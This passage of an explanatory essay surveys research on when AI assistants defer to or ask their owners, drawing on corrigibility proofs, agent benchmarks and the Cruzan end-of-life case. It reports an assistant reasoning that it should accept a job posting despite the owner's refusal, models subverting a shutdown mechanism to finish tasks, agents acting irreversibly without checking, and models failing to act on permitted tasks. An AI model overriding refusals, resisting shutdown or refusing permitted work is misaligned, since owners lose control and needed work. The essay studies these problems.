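A related objection, which the website Arbital calls the problem of fully updated deference, is that a system defers only while it can still learn from people's reactions. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to wait, even if its conclusion is wrong. Suppose the assistant considers only A and B, has seen fourteen working evenings in a row, and assumes that one answer in twenty is a slip. It is then 99.7% sure of A. If the owner refuses the posting with a possible loss of 50, the assistant's confidence falls to 94%. Accepting that posting requires only 83% confidence, so the assistant would calculate that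 it should accept despite the owner's explicit refusal.

### Ranking safety above the task

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rank obeying a shutdown instruction above every task. If an ordinary utility function gave obedience 1,000 points, a task worth 2,000 would outweigh it. Under their ranking, no task reward can make up for ignoring the instruction, and the system compares tasks only among plans that obey it. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

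Benavoli and colleagues also propose letting people say that they cannot compare two options. A system that assumes people can rank everything will treat their changing answers about such options as irrational, and so has less reason to defer to them. They also proved that, when people choose imperfectly, a system can remain under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want. A reward model that gives each answer a single score does not represent this uncertainty.

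The ranking would make the assistant stop when told to, but it applies only after someone gives that instruction, so it would not make the assistant ask before accepting a posting.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, goes further by rewarding the system for asking. It has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
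3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that change what is possible later.
5. Do the task.

Waiting raises the score for the first objective from −1 to 1, and Nayebi weights this score heavily enough to exceed anything the system could gain on the others. The system therefore waits no matter how sure it is, which answers the problem of fully updated deference. The weighting also avoids a strange result that Nayebi describes from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). When the person and the system see different things, giving the person more information can make the system wait less often.

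A real system would have to learn these objectives from data. Nayebi proved that, for a single decision, the chance of violating a safety objective is at most a constant times the system's error. But this error includes the largest mistake in the learned objectives across all possible situations. A system trained on ordinary evenings could be accurate about all of them and still fail when a job offer arrives. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining problem is data coverage and generalisation.

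Obedience also doesn't guarantee that the system does any good. Nayebi's proof that it does assumes that a person always switches the system off when that would be better, so the person has to examine every proposal. If an assistant proposed fifty small calendar changes a day, its owner would have to review all fifty.

### Penalties for lost options

Another approach limits how much a system may change, without requiring it to ask. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises a system for making situations unreachable that would otherwise have stayed reachable. Attainable utility preservation generalises this from situations to goals. In the one-step version that Nayebi uses,

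penalty = average over the goals of |achievability before − achievability after|

The table shows what this might look like for two postings, with achievability on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Goal | Now | After a permanent posting | After a one-year posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present job | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Live near the grandparents | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Live in the family house | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
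| Speak a second language | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Penalty** | | **0.75** | **0.20** |

If each unit of penalty counts for 20 points, the system must expect a gain of more than 15 points to choose a permanent posting and more than 4 to choose a one-year posting. It can therefore choose the one-year posting on weaker evidence.

The goals that a system preserves its ability to pursue do not have to be its owner's. In a 2020 test in the game SafeLife, a system that preserved its ability to pursue one randomly generated goal completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. The method is therefore useful when a system knows little about what people want. It doesn't require their attention, but it can also block actions that would have benefited them.

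The main weakness is the comparison with doing nothing. Calling an ambulance for an owner who has collapsed changes a lot, so it gets a large penalty, while leaving them on the floor gets none. A system may also undo its own good work to restore what would have happened if it had done nothing. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, but lets small changes build up over many steps.

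*Constructive Alignment* proposes that when a system's estimates of someone's preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable, it should give more weight to that person's ability to shape their future. Researchers call this ability empowerment, and often measure it by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. In the simplest case, someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight futures has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and a decision that leaves only two of them reduces it to 1 bit. To protect the person's options, an assistant following this rule might rent out the family house for a year instead of selling it.

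*Constructive Alignment* states this rule without a formula or a test. Counting futures doesn't measure their value, so eight similar jobs would count for more than a choice between a job and a family. Some commitments, such as marriage, are valuable partly because they close off other options. Keeping options open can also be expensive, since someone has to maintain the house and find tenants. Low confidence triggers the rule, so an assistant wrongly sure of "career first" would not apply it.

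### Situations the designers never considered

Inverse reward design, a 2017 proposal by several of the researchers behind the off-switch game, addresses gaps in the evidence. It treats the reward function designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind, whereas a system normally treats that function as correct everywhere. The designers probably chose it because it led to good behaviour in those situations, and many different true reward functions could explain that choice.

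In the researchers' example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designers want it to prefer dirt paths to grass, and they never think about lava. Their reward function therefore gives no evidence about lava, whose true reward could be anything from a large reward to a large penalty. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around the lava, as the robots did in the researchers' grid-world tests.

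More experience with grass and dirt wouldn't narrow the range for lava, just as more comparisons about lemon didn't reduce the pessimistic estimator's penalty on fish. If an assistant's designers had considered only invitations and deadlines, the assistant would treat living abroad as possibly terrible, no matter how many evenings it had watched.

The method avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, unless the system asks about them. It also works only when a new situation differs from past ones in ways the system can represent. For example, if evenings in deadline weeks and ordinary weeks look the same in the calendar, an assistant that has seen only deadline weeks would not detect that an ordinary week is new.

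### Asking before an irreversible mistake

A system that avoids everything unfamiliar never learns which unfamiliar things are good, while one that tries everything may do irreparable harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the system ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. They proved that, in the worst case, a system that doesn't keep asking at a constant rate is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could always avoid one.

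The outlook improves if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use these assumptions to build a system that also has to perform its task well. In each new situation, it goes through the following steps:

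1. It predicts what the mentor would do.
2. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor took that action.
3. If that situation is further away than a set distance, it asks and does what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise it follows its prediction, but sometimes asks at random to keep learning.

The system acts alone only within a certain distance of a case the mentor has judged, so halving that distance halves the harm a mistake can do. But covering the same range of situations then takes up to 2ⁿ times as many questions to the mentor, where n is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. For ten dimensions, that is up to 1,024 times as many.

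Plaut and colleagues chose a distance that balances the two. Over T situations, the number of questions and the reward lost compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than T. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of situations in which the system asks is T^(−1/(2n + 2)):

| Dimensions | Share over 10,000 situations | Share over 1,000,000 situations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
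| 2 | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% |
| 100 | 96% | 93% |

A description of someone's life has far more than ten dimensions, so a system with only this guarantee might have to ask nearly every time. Plaut and colleagues admit that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions. They suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

Of these rules, this one most directly measures how broad the evidence is. A thousand evenings from one deadline period are all close together, so observing more of them does not reduce the distance to a job offer from abroad. The assistant would ask about the job even if it were 99.9% certain of the owner's answer.

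The guarantee depends on measuring distance perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, the detector would have to treat a spot of 3.1 millimetres as very different from one of 3. Nobody has built such a detector for medical images, let alone for decisions about where to live. The system also does only about as well as its mentor, and an owner who has never lived abroad may be a poor judge of whether to go.

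### How well AI agents know when to stop

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models, all since superseded, on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model should have carried out one task, while a single changed detail in the other should have made it refuse or ask. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. The models were no more likely to hold back from tasks that would change something, such as deleting a file, than from tasks that only required a report.

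In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains that the order of steps matters because an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later.

Newer models are much more careful, but only when something prompts them to be. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things such as cancel a flight reservation for Sophia Silva, when two people with that name might have reservations. They varied what the search tool returned and recorded how often the agent went ahead.

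| Matching records | What the search showed | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| 2 | Only the first | 79% | 93–100% |
| 2 | The first, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| 2 | The first, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| 2 | Both | 20% | 0% |

The newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, never acted when the search showed or counted a second record, but almost always acted when nothing signalled one. Zhao and colleagues proved that no agent can do better when nothing signals a second record, because an agent that can look up only the same information whether there is one record or two will act without asking equally often in both cases. The overlooked deadline is a similar problem, because nothing in the calendar assistant's record signals it.

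Better tools can therefore help in cases where more caution cannot. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the tool checked the customer's street, the share of completed tasks stayed close to what it was without the second customer, as long as the customer knew the street and gave it truthfully.

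Making an action reversible helped less than one might hope. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo their actions, those that had held back acted more often. But most agents that acted despite a count of two told the user about the second record in at most half of those cases. A reversible mistake may become permanent if the owner doesn't know there is anything to undo.

### The cost of asking too often

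*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system should act if some action is acceptable under every preference the person might have, and ask only if there is none. This avoids questions that cannot change the decision. Declining this week's invitations passes this test if only hypotheses A and C are possible, since it suits both, but accepting a permanent posting fails it.

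Li and colleagues tested this on 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting. Half required the system to act, and half required it to ask a question or propose a change to the requirements. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 93% of the tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were failures to act, which it made in 14% of the tasks that required action. It acted when it should have asked or proposed a change in less than 1% of the other tasks. On another set of tasks, spelling out what the answer had to contain raised the share of pairs it got right from 77% to 98%, so unclear instructions caused much of the difficulty.

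The test depends on a complete list of possible preferences. Li and colleagues supplied one, but a real assistant has to write its own. If it leaves out a preference, it may find an action that suits everything on the list and never ask. If it includes every preference it can imagine, no action will suit them all, so it will ask every time.

People who receive too many questions may also stop reading them. In the first hotel example, asking was worth 18 points and booking immediately was worth 10. If Alice approved half of the bad bookings without checking, asking would be worth only 14 points. If she approved everything, asking would be worth 10, no more than booking immediately.

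The same trade-off arises in written rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for special care with potentially destructive actions, and treats the moment before such an action as the time when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. On long tasks, it also encourages Claude to keep working where possible, for example by making its choices clear and reversible, and it leaves Claude to judge how much evidence is enough to act on.

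Zhao and colleagues added one line to the earlier agents' instructions, limiting the agents to what the user's words authorised. When the search counted two records, the share of runs in which they acted fell from 54% to 9%. But most of the agents also became over 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one record and nothing to ask about.

A designer could reduce how often an assistant asks questions by widening its permissions as its record grows. After 300 calendar changes without a mistake, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate for such changes is below 1%, if future changes resemble past ones. That may be enough to stop approving each one. But success with calendar changes is no evidence that the assistant would make the right decision about resigning from a job, so a sensible scheme would keep a separate record for each kind of action. Permissions would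 then widen quickly for frequent, reversible actions. The assistant would always have to ask about a job offer from abroad that comes once in ten years, because such offers are too rare for it to build a record.

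## Acting on inferred wishes in medicine

Doctors cannot ask an unconscious patient whether to keep them alive, so someone else has to decide, often from only a few remarks that people remember the patient making. Stopping treatment cannot be undone. Under the usual standard, called substituted judgement, the person deciding should choose what the patient would have chosen.

### What Nancy Cruzan had said

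The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) concerned a woman whose car overturned in January 1983. Her brain went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes, and she never regained awareness. She could breathe unaided, but the hospital fed her through a tube. Medical experts testified that she could live another thirty years. Her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding, but it refused without a court's approval.

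Cruzan had left no written instructions. A former housemate described a serious half-hour conversation about a year before the accident, in which Cruzan said she would never want to live in a vegetative state and didn't want to live if she couldn't be at least halfway normal. Her sister recalled two earlier conversations, after a stillbirth and a death in the family, in which Cruzan seemed to think death better than being barely kept alive. Her mother, her sister and another friend testified that she would want the feeding to stop, and the guardian the trial court had appointed to represent her agreed.

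The trial court approved the parents' request, but Missouri's supreme court reversed the decision. It called the housemate's evidence unreliable because Cruzan had been reacting informally to other people's illnesses. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling by five votes to four, without deciding what Cruzan wanted. It held that a state may demand "clear and convincing" evidence and that Missouri's court could find her remarks insufficient. One reason was that the remarks covered her situation but never mentioned the action in question, withdrawing treatment or feeding.

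### Who bears the risk of a mistake

Clear and convincing evidence is an intermediate standard, stricter than the one for ordinary lawsuits and less strict than the one for criminal convictions. American courts also require it before the state can deport someone or end a parent's rights. The courts don't express the standard as a percentage. The majority cited a New York court that asked for proof that the patient had "a firm and settled commitment" to ending life support in such circumstances.

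The majority reasoned that a standard of proof determines who bears the risk of error. If doctors wrongly continue treatment, the patient is still alive, and new evidence of their wishes, a medical advance or a change in the law may allow a correction. If doctors wrongly stop, no correction is possible. The majority also pointed out that most states require a will to be in writing, even though this sometimes defeats what the dead person wanted.

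Justice William Brennan answered in dissent that, for the patient, "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable." Nobody can undo years of unwanted treatment, the family's suffering, or the damage to how the patient is remembered. He also objected that Missouri required strong proof that Cruzan would want to stop treatment but none that she would want to continue. Such a rule makes it less likely that treatment will be stopped against a patient's wishes, but more likely that it will be continued against them.

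The two sides disagreed about how much a patient gains when doctors rightly stop treatment, which affects how much evidence doctors need before stopping. Suppose that wrongly stopping treatment harms the patient by 100 points. If a lifetime of unwanted treatment harms the patient by 5 points, doctors need 95% confidence that the patient would want to stop. If it harms the patient by 50 points, they need only 67%.

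The majority's case for waiting depends on the chance that new evidence will appear. Brennan thought new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible", but within months more of Cruzan's acquaintances came forward with similar recollections, and the trial court found the evidence clear and convincing. Doctors removed the tube in December 1990, and she died that month. If her family was right about her wishes, waiting had still harmed her, as Brennan argued, because she had spent nearly eight years in a state she had said she would never want to live in.

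Brennan made two other points that apply beyond this case. In surveys from the 1980s, only 9% to 23% of Americans had written instructions about their treatment, so a rule that in effect required them would ignore what most people wanted. And if treatment is very hard to stop, doctors and families may be afraid to start it, even when it might work. He favoured appointing a guardian to look for more evidence rather than discounting the evidence already there.

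*Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* covers predicting recovery after prolonged seizures. Its panel agreed that most patients would think it far worse to die because of a mistaken prediction of poor recovery than to go through a long period of uncertainty. The panel therefore required high certainty before recommending any predictor, while accepting that patients' values vary greatly.

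### How well relatives predict

In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies of how accurately relatives and other representatives predict patients' choices. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the 16 studies put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 patient-representative pairs. The patient said whether they would want a treatment such as a ventilator, and the representative independently predicted the answer. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

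The representatives' predictions were right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* adds that representatives chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. But it includes a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with much higher accuracy, and a 1997 study in which representatives did better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Family conversations may often be too vague to help, but a structured conversation may be worth having.

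Even the 68% is hard to interpret, because guessing the most common choice is accurate when nearly everyone wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and representatives about a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. The representatives' predictions were 96% accurate, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always predicting "yes" would have been slightly more accurate. The representatives identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

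All these figures come from people who could still speak and were answering questions about hypothetical scenarios. Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient who is already unconscious.

### Whether the wishes last

A correct prediction of what a patient said last year is useful only if the patient would still say it. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked patients about their wishes more than once. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, most patients' wishes were stable, even when their health changed, but about 30% changed unpredictably.

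*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and reached a less reassuring conclusion. In ten of these studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. The share who changed was 7 percentage points higher for each additional time researchers asked. The earlier reviews had relied on studies that asked only twice, a short time apart.

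However, Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, so the share of unstable patients rises the more often they are asked, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose every patient has a fixed wish but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. Then 18% will appear to have changed their minds if asked twice, and 52% if asked seven times, the most in any of the studies.

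Some of the change followed events and so was not noise. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. Such a move may come from a mistaken belief rather than a new value, and a doctor who knew the reason might give it less weight.

Some wishes are also more stable than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six goals three times over 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable ratings for comfort, independence and three other goals, but only 61% did so for extending life, the goal that bears most directly on whether to continue life support.

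Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded in advance. This is sensible for patients who will still be able to take part, but with someone like Cruzan, the only evidence of her wishes is from before she lost the ability to decide.

### A predictor trained on one patient's records

The first proposals for an algorithm to predict an unconscious patient's wishes used data about other people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and describes the formal proposal Rid and Wendler made in 2014. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments, then predict the patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, religion and education.

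Such data can add a lot to a relative's opinion. Suppose 80% of people in the patient's condition would want treatment to stop, and relatives are right 68% of the time whatever the patient wants. If the relative says "stop", the probability that the patient would agree rises to 89%. If the relative says "continue", there is still a 65% chance that the patient would want to stop. A hospital that acted on the more likely wish would therefore overrule every relative who said "continue", because of how strangers had answered a survey.

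Critics object that this fails to respect the patient as an individual. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed the P4, a language model with further training on one patient's own records. These could include:

- emails, blog posts, social media activity, and purchasing and browsing histories
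- treatment decisions in health records, and transcripts of conversations with doctors
- answers to questionnaires about hypothetical treatments
- choices in games or experiments designed to show how the person trades one value off against another
- relatives' answers about what the patient would want

Developers could give medical evidence more weight by repeating it more often during training. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how certain they would be, and how they would want the decision made, including how much say their family should have.

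### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Nobody had tested a P4 when Earp and colleagues proposed it, and by early 2026 they had still not completed one. Other researchers have tested simpler predictors:

| Who predicted | Whose choices | Evidence about each person | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives and other representatives (2006 review) | Patients in 16 studies | Knowing the patient | 68% |
| Machine-learning models | 1,811 Swiss adults | Survey data | Up to 70.6% |
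| GPT-4 | 50 synthetic cancer patients | 28 earlier choices | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 | 605 synthetic kidney patients | 5 earlier choices | 80.0% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the questions differed. The Swiss study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), provides the fairest comparison with relatives. It tested one model that used demographic facts, one that used data likely to be in health records, and one that used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were better than a person's partner at predicting whether that person would want resuscitation. This is good evidence that a predictor could help, at least with a common question that people can answer in a survey.

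We can learn less from the tests of GPT-4, which is now an old model. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, used synthetic patients based on real answers from people with a history of cancer. Given five earlier choices, GPT-4 scored 53%, barely better than a coin flip. Given ten, it scored 64%, and more examples added little. The same group's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* tested GPT-4 on choices between donated kidneys. It scored 75.5% with one earlier choice, and four more added only 4.5 points. Much of its accuracy may therefore come from preferences that most patients share. Simpler statistical models fitted to each patient's choices might do better, as they did when Dickerson and colleagues predicted people's views on who should get a kidney.

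The synthetic kidney patients were also easier to predict than real ones, who can become depressed, misunderstand a prognosis or change their minds after a week in hospital. The researchers gave each synthetic patient fixed weights for features such as how long a kidney would last, then generated choices with a version of the Boltzmann model.

### Autonomy, records and old data

One objection to predictors is that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons, so its prediction doesn't respect their autonomy even when it is correct. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't hold relatives to this standard. If a daughter accurately reports what her father said he wanted, doctors don't ask whether she understands why. This reply is convincing when the P4's prediction is based on similar evidence, but less so when it is based on shopping habits.

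Patients may also care about who decides. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary, and they cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know their wishes. However, a common view in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* was that relatives should decide how to use the predictor. Of the 26 participants, all of whom had made such decisions, 21 supported the idea. The other five would not use it because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not the patient's predicted wishes.

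*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient has left relevant evidence, the family and doctors can read it themselves, and if not, the P4 has nothing useful to learn from. Some cases fall between these two, since nobody can read twenty years of emails in the hours before a decision. But evidence scattered through old emails is usually the least relevant to treatment, and a program that found and displayed the few relevant passages would let the family judge them directly.

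Medical records are more relevant but can misrepresent patients. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* reports a study in which the orders in the record agreed with patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. It attributes this partly to cultural differences in what people want and partly to historical mistrust of medicine. A predictor trained on the orders could not separate these causes, and might treat a patient's distrust of doctors as a wish for every possible treatment.

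Old records may also fail to reflect a patient's current wishes. Earp and colleagues say that developers should honour a patient's request to leave out material such as social media posts from over a decade ago, but this protects only patients who think to ask. Even a recent post may be out of date if the patient was healthy when they wrote it, because serious illness can change what people want.

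A P4 could also sound more certain than its evidence allows, since a language model's confident tone does not indicate whether it is right. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 should report its uncertainty. Checking whether the reported uncertainty is accurate would again require answers that an unconscious patient cannot give.

A version under development avoids some of these problems by asking people in advance. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a program that learns from a person's responses to structured scenarios and records how their priorities shift. This approach abandons the aim of inferring someone's wishes from whatever records they happen to leave, but it produces much more relevant evidence.

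### From one patient to many users

Cruzan's remarks were better evidence than most value-learning systems have. She had spoken seriously about the condition she later ended up in, and several people who knew her well agreed about what she wanted. The calendar assistant's owner has only worked late on some evenings and has said nothing about living abroad. If Missouri could reject Cruzan's remarks, those evenings should not count as proof that the owner wants to emigrate.

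Brennan's objection also applies to an assistant, because a designer who sets a high standard for acting also decides who bears the losses from not acting. The designer could also follow his preference for looking for more evidence by having a second person or program search, before an irreversible action, for facts that would change the conclusion, such as the deadline the assistant overlooked.

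Doctors act on relatives' predictions of a patient's wishes, which are only 68% accurate, because the patient cannot answer and because continuing treatment is also a decision. This does not justify acting on equally weak evidence when an assistant's owner is merely busy, because the assistant can wait for a reply. It can also learn from its owner's complaints, whereas a hospital could use a bad predictor for years without any patient correcting it.

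The court in Cruzan's case also knew that her own wishes were supposed to settle the matter, even though her family suffered too, so it made sense to collect everything she had said. A chatbot with millions of users can't be guided by any single person's wishes in this way, because clear and convincing evidence of what one user wants may not show what another wants.

A single predictor used in every hospital would also tend to repeat its mistakes on the same kinds of patient, especially those who want something unusual for people like them. Its average accuracy could hide this completely, as it did in the stroke study. If 10,000 families each made their own prediction, many of their mistakes would instead come from misunderstandings peculiar to one family.
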